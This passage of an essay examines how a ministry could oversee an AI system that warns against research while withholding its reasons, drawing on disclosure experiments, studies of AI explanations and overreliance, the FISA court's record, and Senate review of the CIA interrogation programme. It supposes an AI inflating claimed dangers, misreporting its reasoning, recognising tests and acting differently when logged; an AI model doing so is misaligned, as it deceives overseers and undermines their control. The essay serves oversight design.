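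This is a serious weakness in the rule, because the claimant can influence the size of the benefit. A system that wanted to stop a line of research would only have to hint at a large enough catastrophe to bring the required chance close to zero. If the ministry halted work at every such hint, unsound claims would always succeed and it could expect more of them. So the ministry should get its estimate of the benefit from someone other than the system, such as a virologist who knows how bad an accident in this kind of laboratory could plausibly be.

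The ministry can also reduce the loss by pausing the work instead of ending it. Closing a laboratory for good may destroy years of work, while a two-week pause may only spoil some cultures and annoy the scientists. Suppose that, on an arbitrary scale, the pause does 2 units of harm if the warning is unsound and prevents 20 units if it is sound. The official then needs to be only about 9% sure that the warning is sound, so she can pause the work without knowing the system's reasons while a reviewer reads them. This works only if the pause ends and the reviewer sees the reasons during it.

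### People give silence too much credit

An official who ignored the silence would put the chance of soundness at 90% instead of 31%. People do make this sort of mistake, though usually in a milder form. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unravelling with a simple two-player game. The sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and the receiver then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed high.

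Senders revealed good numbers and withheld bad ones. In theory, receivers should answer silence with a guess of 1, which would leave senders no reason to hide anything higher. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, so it made sense for senders to withhold bad numbers. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and on average their expectations were accurate.

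In the model, credulity has the same effect as a real exception. Suppose nobody has a dangerous reason, but the overseer assumes that silent claimants have an average quality of 0.25. Claimants whose quality is below 0.25 then do better by staying silent, and their true average is half what the overseer believes. A ministry with a credulous overseer could therefore get false claims of danger even if true ones never occurred.

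Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. A buyer who is repeatedly disappointed by unlabelled goods may learn to distrust them. But the ministry may see one outbreak warning in ten years, and if it stops the research, it may never find out whether the warning was right. Testing the system on old projects might also give officials some practice. The players in the game also knew that silent senders had no excuse. It is probably harder to be properly sceptical of a system whose excuse might be true.

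### Explanations can mislead too

People who hear an AI's reasons do not always judge its advice better, which weakens the case for the ministry to insist on hearing them. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 real entries to a global health competition should go on to the next round. They judged some entries without AI advice, some with a bare pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some with a recommendation and a written rationale.

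In a study by Lane and colleagues, evaluators who had an AI's help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. Whether the AI gave a rationale made no significant difference on factual criteria, but on matters of judgement evaluators followed it 12 points more often when it gave one. Experts were as susceptible as everyone else, but the researchers counted people as experts if they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it, which differs from the subject expertise a virologist has about a virus.

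The team's findings on the rationales have become less favourable over time. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers 3,002 decisions, reported that AI recommendations with and without rationales both led to better screening than people managed alone, and that the rationales increased compliance without adding any quality. In the newest version, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the bare recommendations improved decisions but the explained ones did not, because evaluators too readily followed advice to reject entries that an independent panel of experts would have let through.

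The explanation for this has also changed. The team first noticed that evaluators who clicked around more were more likely to overrule the AI's factual objections, especially when they had a rationale to read, and took this as a sign of scrutiny. It now argues that rationales discourage people from overruling bad advice by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". It seems safer to rely on the finding in every version, that people comply more when the AI gives its reasons. That finding is uncomfortable for the ministry, whose system also recommends rejecting a piece of health research.

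A second team, Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and two colleagues, has moved in the opposite direction. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), they first reported a "persuasion paradox", in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained itself in fluent prose and 37.5% when it gave only a number for its confidence. In August 2026 they revised the paper, dropped the word "persuasion" and reported that the differences in catching errors narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). They now conclude that no single kind of support works best for every task.

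SmarterArticles suggests that an explanation helps or hurts depending on whether the reader can check it. Several other results fit this. In the MIT Solve experiment, the rationales swayed people on questions of judgement but not on questions of fact. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that in many studies explanations failed to stop people from accepting wrong advice, but that Helena Vasconcelos and her colleagues found they can help when engaging with them takes less effort or brings more benefit. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes a study of skin cancer diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to an AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors.

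So it matters a great deal who hears the dangerous reason. An official who knows no biology may come away from a fluent account of a possible outbreak more confident but no better informed. A virologist can check whether the method would work, but she should probably write down her own view of the planned experiments before she reads the system's argument. If a persuasive text cut the share of bad claims she caught from 80% to 40%, the chance that a claim she approved was sound would fall from 68% to 42%, not far above the chance with no reviewer.

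### Reasons that people choose not to read

Overseers may also choose not to look at reasons that are freely available. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked people to act as loan officers for a private American lender and decide on real $10,000 loans. An AI had rated one of two unemployed borrowers low risk and the other high risk. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the ratings when they could, but only about 45% chose to see how the AI had reached them. Chan's advance plan for the study, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), called for 2,500 participants in the main experiment.

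Incentives explain part of that gap. Some participants earned a larger bonus if the loans were repaid. They were keener than the others to see the AI's predictions but more likely to avoid its explanations, especially after hearing that these might involve race and gender. When the study drew attention to fairness audits, these participants skipped the explanations about 10 percentage points more often than those with neutral pay. The difference almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' race and gender. People who did learn that the AI had penalised non-white or female borrowers were more likely to overrule it, so those who skipped the explanations were avoiding information that might have changed their decision.

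An AI's silence may suit an overseer who has the wrong incentives. Suppose a minister would take the blame for an outbreak but not for a treatment that nobody developed. He has little to gain from learning that the AI's warning was weak, and if the AI says its reasons are too dangerous to explain, he has a respectable reason not to ask. It would be better if the decision to send in a reviewer did not depend on him.

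Chan also found a simpler mistake in a second experiment, which did not involve fairness. Participants considered a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had spent two years out of work. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the cause. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because a label based on the gap would now be a mistake they could correct. Yet they offered 25.6% less for it. Their offers rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan walked them through this logic.

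The ministry's virologist is in a similar position to those participants. She may know, for instance, that another laboratory tried a crucial step years ago and could not make it work. That knowledge is of little use until she learns whether the system's warning depends on that step. She could do more with the system's reasons than anyone else, though officials might think such a well-informed expert hardly needs to see them.

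## A court that hears one side in secret: the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

A virologist who hears an AI's dangerous reason in private hears only the AI's side. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has worked in roughly this way since 1978. It decides whether the government may tap the phones or search the property of suspected spies and terrorists. The suspects do not know about the hearing, since a spy who knew would change his behaviour. The Chief Justice picks the court's eleven judges from the ordinary federal courts, and the government may show them its most sensitive secrets.

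### How an application reaches a judge

*Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), by the Justice Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, describes how the FBI applies for a surveillance order. An FBI agent fills in a form with facts suggesting that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Several layers of FBI supervisors and lawyers approve the form, and a Justice Department lawyer turns it into an application. The court usually receives an advance copy and may send back questions. The FBI's director or deputy director must certify that ordinary methods could not reasonably obtain the information, and the Attorney General or a senior deputy must approve the final version. The judge then decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An order against an American lasts up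 to 90 days, and the government can ask to renew it.

The judge relies on the government's declaration that the facts in the application are accurate. The evidence for them stays with the FBI in a "Woods file", named after the FBI lawyer who devised the procedure. The FBI introduced these files in 2001, after the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications. The agent must add a document supporting each statement of fact, and a supervisor must check the file and sign a form.

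A complete Woods file shows that the statements in an application have support, but it does not show what the agent left out. To learn about omissions, the court depends on the duty of candour. When a judge hears only one side, American rules of professional conduct require that side's lawyer to disclose all the important facts the lawyer knows, including unfavourable ones. The court's own rules also require the government to correct a false statement as soon as it discovers one. But a lawyer can disclose only what the agent has passed on.

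Nobody represents the target at the surveillance court's hearings. Judges also approve ordinary wiretaps after hearing one side, but a defendant may be able to challenge those later. The Inspector General notes that surveillance court orders generally face no such challenge. In the ministry's case, a single AI system would be the investigator, the witness and the lawyer, and nobody else would be responsible for asking what it had left out.

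### Nearly every application succeeds

Between 1979 and 2012 the court approved almost 34,000 applications and refused about a dozen, so critics called it a rubber stamp. Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, replied in letters to the Senate in 2013 that the court's lawyers read advance copies of applications, ask for more evidence and tell the government when a judge is likely to refuse. He said the government then improves weak applications or drops them. He reported that from July to September 2013, 24.4% of matters changed substantively because of the court's questions or decisions.

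Official figures since 2015 also count applications that the government withdrew after such a warning. By that measure, the court dealt with 1,614 applications in 2017. It granted 1,147 as proposed, modified 391, and refused 50 in part and 26 in full.

This is a good answer to the charge that the judges sign whatever they receive, but it doesn't show whether the applications are true. The court would approve nearly all of them if they were all honest, or if it could not recognise the dishonest ones. Someone has to compare the applications with the facts to find out which is the case.

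### Telephone records in bulk

Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. In May 2006 the court began using it to order telephone companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) daily records of millions of Americans' calls. The records showed which number had called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant because it contained terrorists' calls, which analysts could not find without the rest.

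In *Secret Law*, Manes (2018) calls this reading of the statute "novel, aggressive, and secret". The first order contained almost no legal reasoning. For seven years, until August 2013, no judge on the court wrote a full justification, though Deeks may be right that writing reasons down exposes bad ones. By then, according to the government, fourteen judges had approved the programme on 34 occasions.

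The court's main safeguard was that analysts could look up a phone number only if they could state reasonable grounds for linking it to a terrorist group. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers told the court that the NSA had been breaking this rule since the programme began. Every day, an automated system compared new records with an "alert list" of numbers. Of the 17,835 numbers on the list by then, only 1,935 had met the standard.

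In an order that March, Walton found that the government had repeatedly misdescribed the list to the court, and that the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". The NSA explained that nobody there had a complete technical understanding of the system. Walton made the agency seek the court's permission for individual searches, except in emergencies, until that September. The error had lasted two years and eight months, and the judges learned of it only because the government's lawyers noticed it.

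Nobody needs to have lied for this to happen, and the same is true when an AI system misreports how it reached its advice.

Walton did not challenge the reading of Section 215, and hardly anyone else could. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the orders to the *Guardian*. The leak allowed the American Civil Liberties Union, a customer of the telephone company in that order, to sue in open court. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme, nine years after the surveillance court first approved it.

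An opponent might not have changed the surveillance court's mind. A trial judge in New York had heard both sides and agreed with the government, and in the summer of 2015 a surveillance court judge declined to follow the Second Circuit's ruling. But once the public knew about the programme, Congress could decide whether to keep it, and it ended bulk collection in the USA Freedom Act of June 2015. By then, a federal privacy board with access to the secret material had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. An overseer who accepts a secret method because of its benefits should probably check those benefits too.

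Manes points out that few people object when a judge keeps a particular search warrant secret, but secrecy about the law on searches is much harder to defend. By the same reasoning, the ministry could publish the standard of evidence it requires to close a laboratory on an AI's advice.

### Internet messages the court had not been told about

In 2008 Congress added Section 702 to the surveillance act. It let the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate order for each target. Instead, the court reviewed the government's general procedures once a year, including those for choosing targets, limiting what agencies kept about Americans, and searching the results.

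In May 2011 the government told the court that part of this collection did not work as it had said. When the NSA took traffic directly from internet cables, it could not always separate one email from others in the same bundle, so it also collected messages that had nothing to do with a target, including some between people inside the United States. In October, Judge John Bates wrote that this was "the third instance in less than three years" in which the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme. The alert list was one of the earlier two.

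Bates had wanted more than a corrected description. While the court questioned the government that summer, NSA analysts read a representative sample of 50,440 bundles. He estimated from the results that the agency was acquiring tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. He ruled that the procedures violated the statute and the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The NSA tightened them, and he approved the new version in November.

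The government had found this error itself, about three years after the court first approved collection under Section 702, but Judge Bates established how serious it was by asking questions. A reviewer who doubts an AI's account of its work could likewise ask for a sample of the work itself. The public could not read Bates's opinion until August 2013, after Snowden's leaks.

### The Carter Page applications

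The third failure concerned facts about Carter Page, who had advised Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign and whom the FBI suspected of working with Russia. The court approved surveillance of him on 21 October 2016 and renewed it three times, with a different judge each time.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (December 2019) listed at least 17 significant errors and omissions. The FBI had relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, and had overstated how much prosecutors had trusted his past information and how much of it others had confirmed. Steele's FBI handler had never approved this description and later told investigators he would not have. In January 2017 Steele's main source contradicted him on several critical points, but the FBI kept using his reports in its renewal applications.

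The FBI also failed to tell the court that Page had been an approved CIA contact for years and had told the agency about some of his meetings with Russians. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email to state that Page had not been a source. The lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. The Justice Department conceded that the last two of the four orders were invalid.

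These errors took just over three years to come out, and none of the four judges had found them. The Inspector General's staff examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses. They found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to open the investigation. A judge would have seen much the same application if every statement in it had been true, so reading it more carefully would have helped only a little.

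### Twenty-nine more applications

The FBI's poor handling of one politically charged case might have been an exception. To find out, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reviewed 29 other applications to watch Americans, from a total of 3,399 over five years. The auditors did not choose them at random, so the results may not hold exactly for the rest.

The FBI could not find the original Woods file for four of the 29 applications. The auditors found apparent errors or inadequately supported statements in each of the other 25, with an average of about 20 per application and about 65 in the worst one. When the auditors published these early results in March 2020, the court ordered the government to work out how much the problems mattered.

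| What the audit and the government's follow-up found | Number |
|---|---|
| Errors in the 29 applications that the department reported to the court | 209 |
| Errors that the department considered material, meaning capable of influencing the judge | 4 |
| Further statements without adequate support in the Woods file, though the FBI later found it elsewhere | 209 |
| Woods files missing or incomplete, among more than 7,000 applications | at least 183 |

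The department found no errors in two of the 29 applications and concluded that none of the 209 errors in the others had undermined a finding of probable cause. These findings favour the FBI and suggest that the Page case was unusually bad. However, the department was assessing its own applications, and the Inspector General did not check its judgement about which errors were material.

Some of those judgements look lenient. One application placed a target's return flight in the country whose spying worried the FBI, although the file showed it was on a different continent. The department called this error immaterial. It did count an error as material when an application reported a target's support for an organisation but omitted evidence that the target had said this to provoke law enforcement officers. If an AI's developer or the AI itself decided which of the AI's mistakes mattered, the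 ministry would have good reason to ask for a second opinion.

The audit also explains why earlier checks had achieved so little. The Justice Department had been telling FBI offices in advance which applications it would review, which gave them an advantage similar to that of an AI system that can recognise a test. The official who swore to the truth of an application was usually a headquarters manager who did not know the case in depth. The department has since dropped the advance notice, and agents who work on the case now swear to the facts. In May 2020 its lawyers also began searching a sample of case files for important facts that agents had left out of applications, a check the Woods procedure had never required.

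### Outside lawyers

The USA Freedom Act of 2015 also gave the court a way to hear from someone other than the government. The court keeps a list of at least five outsiders who can obtain security clearance. When an application raises a new or significant question of law, the court must appoint one of them as an amicus curiae, or friend of the court, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. An amicus advises the judge and does not represent the target, so amici provide weaker opposition than the special advocates used in Britain and Canada. The court appoints amici in only a small fraction of its cases.

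The court's amici have had some success. In 2018 they argued that the FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data for Americans' messages were unlawful, and in October Judge James Boasberg largely agreed. The ruling became public a year later, and Statt (2019) reported in *FBI violated Americans’ privacy by abusing access to NSA surveillance data* that FBI agents had made tens of thousands of unauthorised searches in 2017 and 2018. A higher court upheld part of the ruling, and the FBI changed its rules.

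That dispute was mainly about whether a set of rules complied with the law, and the amici could argue it from the same papers as the judge. They would have helped much less in the Page case, which depended on facts in FBI and CIA files. No amicus took part in that case, and one who had would have read the same misleading applications as the judges.

Bates had made a similar point in January 2014, when he wrote to Congress on behalf of the judiciary to oppose a permanent advocate. He argued that the advocate could not speak to the target or investigate independently. He also feared that agencies would volunteer less to the court if an adversary were going to see it. A critic of the ministry's AI would be less limited, since they could rerun the system on altered files.

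Congress has nevertheless tried to expand the role. After the Page report, the Senate voted 77 to 19 in 2020 to involve amici in more sensitive cases, such as those about political campaigns, and to give them more access to evidence. The bill never became law. In 2024 Congress made it normal practice to appoint an amicus in the yearly review of Section 702, but limited amici to the issues the court identifies.

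### The case for the court

The court's defenders can fairly say that any system for catching spies has to begin with a hearing that the spy does not attend, and that the judges have ruled against the government in important cases. Walton restricted the telephone programme, Bates rejected procedures that the NSA had used for years, and Boasberg rejected FBI procedures. In the first two cases, the government had reported the problem itself, so the duty of candour worked, though slowly. An agency had some reason to admit problems because it expected to appear before the same judges every week.

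Donohue (2019), in *(Dys)Functional Secrecy*, argues by contrast that hearing one party in private increases the risk of poor decisions. Both views fit the record, because the court has been better at dealing with violations of general rules than at finding false statements about individuals. Engineers, compliance staff and government lawyers are likely to notice a violation that affects thousands of records, and any of them may report it. An omission from one application may be known only to the few people who made it. The ministry's single unexplained warning is closer to an omission of this kind.

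Appearing regularly before the same reviewer would give an AI adviser a similar incentive to be honest only if being caught affected how the ministry treated the AI's later advice. The reviewer would also need a source of information that the AI did not control, such as logs of the papers it had read and the tools it had used. The surveillance court had no such source, although the Inspector General did in the Page case.

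### Section 702 in 2026

In April 2024, Congress tightened the rules on searching Section 702 data for Americans' messages. FBI agents had to record a reason for each search and get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer, and the Justice Department had to audit the searches. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by an advocacy group that wants stricter limits, reports that the department's overseers learned in August 2024 of an FBI "filtering" tool that let agents search the data without any of these steps. The department told the court, which described the problem in a March 2025 opinion. The FBI had stopped using the tool by then.

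The tool also made the public figures less reliable. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The Brennan Center points out that the FBI did not count searches made with the tool, so nobody knows the true total for 2024 or how far searches fell from 2022. A ministry that judged an AI by the number of violations in its logs would have the same problem if some of the AI's actions were not logged.

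On 17 March 2026 the court issued another opinion, which is still secret. According to press reports cited by the Brennan Center, the FBI had been using a second, similar tool, and the NSA and CIA had such tools too. The court ordered the agencies to re-engineer them, according to government talking points obtained by the *New York Times* and quoted in The American Prospect (2026). It also approved another year of collection, as Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026) reported.

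Section 702 was due to expire that April, and Congress could not agree on whether to require a warrant before officials search for Americans' messages. After a ten-day extension, the House voted 235 to 191 to renew it for three years with heavier criminal penalties for abuse, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The Senate did not pass the bill, and on 30 April both chambers agreed to extend the power until 12 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). In early June the Senate voted against advancing a long renewal, and the power lapsed.

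Collection continued despite the lapse. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the law keeps existing court approvals in force until they expire, in this case in March 2027. After that, the government would generally need an individual order for each target. The amici provisions are in a different part of the surveillance act and survived the lapse. Congress did not expand them.

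Supporters of renewing Section 702 have a serious argument. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under it. In November three senior officials warned Congress that delay would endanger lives. By 18 November some members of both parties wanted to restore the power before the new Congress met, possibly through the annual defence bill, but negotiators had not decided whether to include it there.

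Most people in this debate have not read the March opinion. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to publish it by 15 May, before the Senate debated renewal, but the administration did not. The law required publication within 180 days, which meant by 13 September. Baratta (2026) reported nearly two weeks later, in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, that the administration had missed this deadline too. The advocacy group EPIC sued for the opinion on 24 November.

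Before the June vote, Senator Ron Wyden (2026) told his colleagues in a letter that the opinion described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. He could not say in that letter what the abuses were, but he had put the details in a second, classified letter that senators and their cleared staff could read in the Senate's secure office.

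## A committee with security clearance: the US Senate and the CIA's detention programme

Wyden belongs to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, whose members may read secrets that the government keeps from most other senators. After journalists exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies, the Senate set up the committee in 1976 and the House of Representatives created a similar one a year later. Such a committee has some advantages over the surveillance court, because it can follow one programme for years with its own cleared staff and has a say in the agencies' budgets. But it mostly knows what the agencies choose to tell it. From 2002 to 2006, only two of the committee's senators received briefings on how the CIA was interrogating suspected terrorists.

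### How the committees learn of secret operations

American law requires the president to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The strictest rules apply to covert action, in which the government tries to influence events abroad while hiding its role. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) explains that the president must approve each covert action in a document called a finding and normally send it to the committees before the action begins. Each agency decides which of its other intelligence activities are significant enough to report.

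The committees cannot veto a covert action. They can object and eventually cut off its funding, though the CIA usually starts an operation with a contingency fund that Congress has already filled.

In "extraordinary circumstances", the president may inform only the "Gang of Eight": the two parties' leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. Erwin (2013), in *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, traces this option to 1980, when President Carter did not tell the committees in advance about a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The Senate committee's chairman, Birch Bayh, suggested that future presidents could tell a few members, so that somebody in Congress would know. By custom, agencies also brief the committees' senior members, the "Gang of Four", on some other sensitive matters, though neither the law nor the committees'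 rules provide for this.

Leaders who attend these briefings can do little with what they hear. In January 2006 Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, wrote to President Bush to complain that members briefed on an NSA surveillance programme could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. Her Senate counterpart, Jay Rockefeller, had told Vice President Cheney in a handwritten letter in 2003 that without staff or lawyers to consult he could not properly evaluate the same programme, much less endorse it. He kept a sealed copy of the letter.

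Defenders of the practice reply that leaders can take their objections directly to the president. Peter Hoekstra, a Republican former chairman of the House committee, said he had done this at least once and got a policy changed. This suggests that leaders can have influence, but they have to notice a problem before they can object to it. If only the health minister heard the AI's reason, and he could not write it down or repeat it to a virologist, he would be in much the same position as Rockefeller.

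Congress eased the isolation slightly in 2010. The president must now give written reasons for restricting a briefing on covert action. After 180 days he must either give every committee member access or explain why he still cannot.

### Four years of briefings for two senators

After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad. It subjected at least 39 of them to what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, such as prolonged sleep deprivation. Interrogators waterboarded three prisoners, pouring water over each bound man's face to make him feel that he was drowning.

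According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), the committee's leaders first heard about the interrogation techniques in September 2002, after interrogators had already used them on the prisoner Abu Zubaydah. For the next four years the CIA briefed only the chairman and vice chairman. The CIA (2013) later said the White House had imposed this limit, though the agency "undoubtedly was comfortable" with it. It also said the two leaders received regular briefings, including some from its inspector general about problems in the programme.

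The CIA videotaped interrogations of Abu Zubaydah and another prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, and destroyed the tapes in 2005. *Senate Report on CIA Torture* (2014), by the advocacy group Human Rights First, notes that the White House counsel and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all the intelligence agencies, had objected to the tapes' destruction.

The full committee got its first briefing on 6 September 2006, the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. By then, 117 of the 119 known prisoners had entered CIA custody. Michael Hayden, the CIA's new director, gave the briefing, and he was the only director to brief every member on the programme. The committee later concluded that his briefings also contained many inaccuracies, but at the time its members still had nothing to check the agency's account against.

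### From briefings to cables

In December 2007 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, assured the Senate Intelligence Committee that written cables from the prisons described the interrogations well enough, and he let its staff read them. This gave the committee something to check the CIA's briefings against. In 2008 the staff went through thousands of cables about the detainees Abu Zubaydah and al-Nashiri. Dianne Feinstein, who became the committee's chairman in 2009, later told the Senate, in March 2014, that the cables described much harsher treatment than the briefings had. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to study the whole programme.

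The committee's legal powers were much the same in 2008 as in 2002, but its staff were now reading cables that CIA officers had written to each other instead of accounts that the agency had prepared for senators. An officer at a prison had to tell headquarters roughly what had happened, because headquarters was deciding what to do next. The cables were not neutral, but their writers had less reason to reassure the reader.

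The ministry could likewise ask for records its AI system produced while working, such as its searches, the files it opened and its messages to other AI agents. These would probably be better evidence than a memo written for officials. But if the system knew that officials might read them, it might behave differently, and the records would not be as good as the cables.

### Twenty claimed successes

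From early 2009 to late 2012 a small group of committee staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records, including cables, emails, internal memoranda and interview transcripts. Their full study is over 6,700 pages long and remains secret. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, with 20 conclusions.

Much of the study tests the CIA's claim to the White House, the Justice Department and Congress that its techniques had produced intelligence it could not have obtained otherwise, and that this intelligence had stopped attacks and saved lives. The staff took 20 of the successes the agency had cited most often or most prominently. For each, they used the records to establish what the CIA had known, when it had learned it and from whom.

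The committee concluded that the CIA's account was fundamentally wrong in all 20 cases. In some, the staff found no connection between the success and anything a prisoner said during or after the techniques. In the rest, the government already had the information from another source, or the prisoner had given it before interrogators used the techniques on him. For example, the CIA credited the techniques with identifying Jose Padilla, an American it suspected of planning to set off a radioactive bomb. The committee found that Abu Zubaydah had told FBI agents about Padilla in April 2002, more than three months before the CIA used the techniques that the Justice Department had approved.

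The ministry could adapt this test if its system, or the company selling it, cited past warnings as a reason to trust the next one. Officials could check whether anyone already knew of each danger and whether the warning changed the project.

### The CIA's reply

The committee adopted the study in December 2012, and the CIA responded in June 2013. The agency admitted that it had been unprepared to run prisons, had held some people under a flawed reading of its legal authority and had rarely held senior managers responsible for failures. It also admitted that contractors who helped design the techniques had a conflict of interest, because they had also assessed whether the techniques worked. But it defended most of its claims about the 20 successes.

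| The CIA's verdict on its own past claims | Cases |
|---|---|
| Consistently accurate | 11 |
| Imprecise in a single, isolated statement | 4 |
| Imprecise or mistaken, but without much effect on the main point | 4 |
| Wrong on several occasions, including in a speech by President Bush | 1 |

In the last case, the CIA had said that prisoners' information helped stop an attack on the American consulate in Karachi. It now said the information had revealed a plot and led the consulate to protect its staff better.

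The CIA made a larger concession about all 20. It wrote that its officers had sincerely believed they could not have got the information any other way, but that such claims were "inherently speculative". It had never comprehensively studied whether the techniques worked. For years, then, it had presented a guess to its overseers as a finding. The CIA also argued, reasonably, that nobody could now know what gentler questioning would have produced.

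The agency objected most strongly to the charge that it had deliberately misled people. It argued that this would have required three directors and a large number of analysts and other officers to keep up a conspiracy for years. It also complained that the committee's staff had not interviewed anyone who took part in the programme.

### The Republicans' objections

Six Republican members of the committee also criticised the lack of interviews. Chambliss, Burr and colleagues (2014), in *Minority Views*, explain that their side stopped taking an active part in the study soon after August 2009, when the Justice Department widened a criminal investigation into the treatment of prisoners. They expected many witnesses to refuse to talk, and the CIA would not compel its employees to appear. But the department closed the investigation at the end of August 2012, and the committee voted 9 to 6 to adopt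 the study that December. Chambliss and colleagues argue that the committee could have questioned witnesses in the months between.

Feinstein answered that the staff had drawn on interviews by the CIA's inspector general and its oral history programme, as well as earlier testimony to the committee. These would not have let the staff put their own conclusions to the people they criticized. The objection is strongest against findings about intent, because cables can show that a briefing was false but may not show whether the person who gave it knew. It is weaker against the findings that briefings did not match the records.

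Chambliss and colleagues also argue that the staff defined success too narrowly, because they gave the programme no credit when a prisoner confirmed or clarified something that another source had already reported. Such confirmation can be valuable, as the CIA argued in the case of the courier who led it to Osama bin Laden. The committee found that much of the critical intelligence on the courier came from outside the programme. The CIA replied that it could not distinguish him from many other associates of bin Laden until prisoners put those reports in context.

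Both sides could be right about the courier. The staff were testing whether information had been "otherwise unavailable", so they were right to leave out anything the CIA already had. Their method is less suited to judging whether the interrogations were useful at all.

The Republicans' most damaging example is the Padilla case. They found in the same CIA records that interrogators had deprived Abu Zubaydah of sleep for 126.5 out of 136 hours in the days up to and including the session in which he identified Padilla. The Justice Department had not yet approved the techniques, and the FBI agents were trying to win his trust, but the records cannot show whether he talked because of the agents' approach or because he was exhausted.

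They also complained that the staff had initially requested the emails of only 64 people, that the committee had voted before letting the intelligence agencies check the facts, and that the study contained no recommendations. They thought it ignored how strongly CIA officers feared a second attack. Even so, they agreed that the CIA had made some inaccurate claims about effectiveness.

The six million pages of CIA records improved the senators' debate, though the senators still disagreed. Before 2008, a senator who doubted the CIA's account could only ask the agency whether it was true. By 2014, senators from both parties were citing particular cables and counting the hours detainees had slept, and each side could catch the other's mistakes.

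### The CIA searches its overseers' files

The CIA had insisted that the committee's staff work in a building it leased, on a computer network it built and ran. The Democratic and Republican staff each had a separate drive on the network. In letters from 2009, the CIA and the committee more or less agreed that no one at the CIA except technicians could enter those drives, and then only to keep the network running.

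Early on, in May 2010, the CIA removed 926 documents from the committee's side without telling the staff. It removed them because it had supplied the documents before lawyers could check whether the White House might want to withhold them. After Feinstein protested, the White House agreed that the CIA should have given notice.

The worse dispute concerned summaries that CIA staff had written of the same records for Leon Panetta, then the agency's director. The CIA regarded the summaries as private, but committee staff had obtained copies. In her March 2014 speech, Feinstein said that committee staff had found them with a search tool the CIA provided. She also said that in the summaries CIA staff had acknowledged serious wrongdoing that the agency then disputed in its official reply.

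The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) describes what the agency did when it suspected that the staff had these documents. In January 2014 two CIA lawyers had three technicians search the Democratic staff's drive. The director, John Brennan, learned that the inquiry had widened and ordered a halt. The agency's security office nevertheless ran its own review, searching all of those staff members' emails on the network for keywords and reading some of them. The CIA also reported the staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime.

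The inspector general concluded that all five employees had acted improperly, that the technicians had not been candid when first interviewed, and that the criminal report had no factual basis. VICE News' *The Google Search That Made the CIA Spy on the US Senate* quotes a letter in which Brennan acknowledged the improper access. The Justice Department did not prosecute anyone. The public initially got only a one-page version, the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014), but the CIA released a redacted copy of the longer report in January 2015.

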